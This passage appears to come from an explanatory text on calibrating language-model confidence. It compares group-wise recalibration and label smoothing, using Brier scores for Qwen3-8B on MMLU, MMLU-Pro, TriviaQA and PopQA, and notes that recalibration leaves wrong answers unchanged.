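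Fedorova and colleagues correct scores by group. Their algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers involved. It replaces the score there with the observed accuracy and repeats until every group is within the tolerance. Each replacement lowers the Brier score on the calibration data by exactly the weighted squared gap. The table shows Brier scores on held-out questions for Qwen3-8B.

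| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement comes from the single correction, but using groups improves results further on all four sets. The method needs labeled examples that resemble the questions users will ask, and each corrected score worked best on the benchmark that supplied its labels. Fedorova and colleagues did not group answers by value. A developer could do so with audited labels, but this is untested in a weighted model.

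Label smoothing acts earlier, during fine-tuning, by moving a small part of each label's probability to the other possible tokens. Huang and colleagues found that it reduced calibration error after SFT with little effect on accuracy, though it helped the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models much less than the 8-billion-parameter one. It reduces general overconfidence but does not reverse the effect of the weights. In the yes/no example, smoothing by 10% would raise the learned 0.125 to 0.16, closer to the true 0.3, but lower the learned 0.75 to 0.73, further from the true 0.9.

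Recalibrating a score also doesn't change the model's answers. In the table of 1,000 answers, a correction by group would lower the confidence on easy, valuable questions from 80% to 60%. That would help someone decide which answers to check, but 40 of the 100 answers to those questions would still be wrong.
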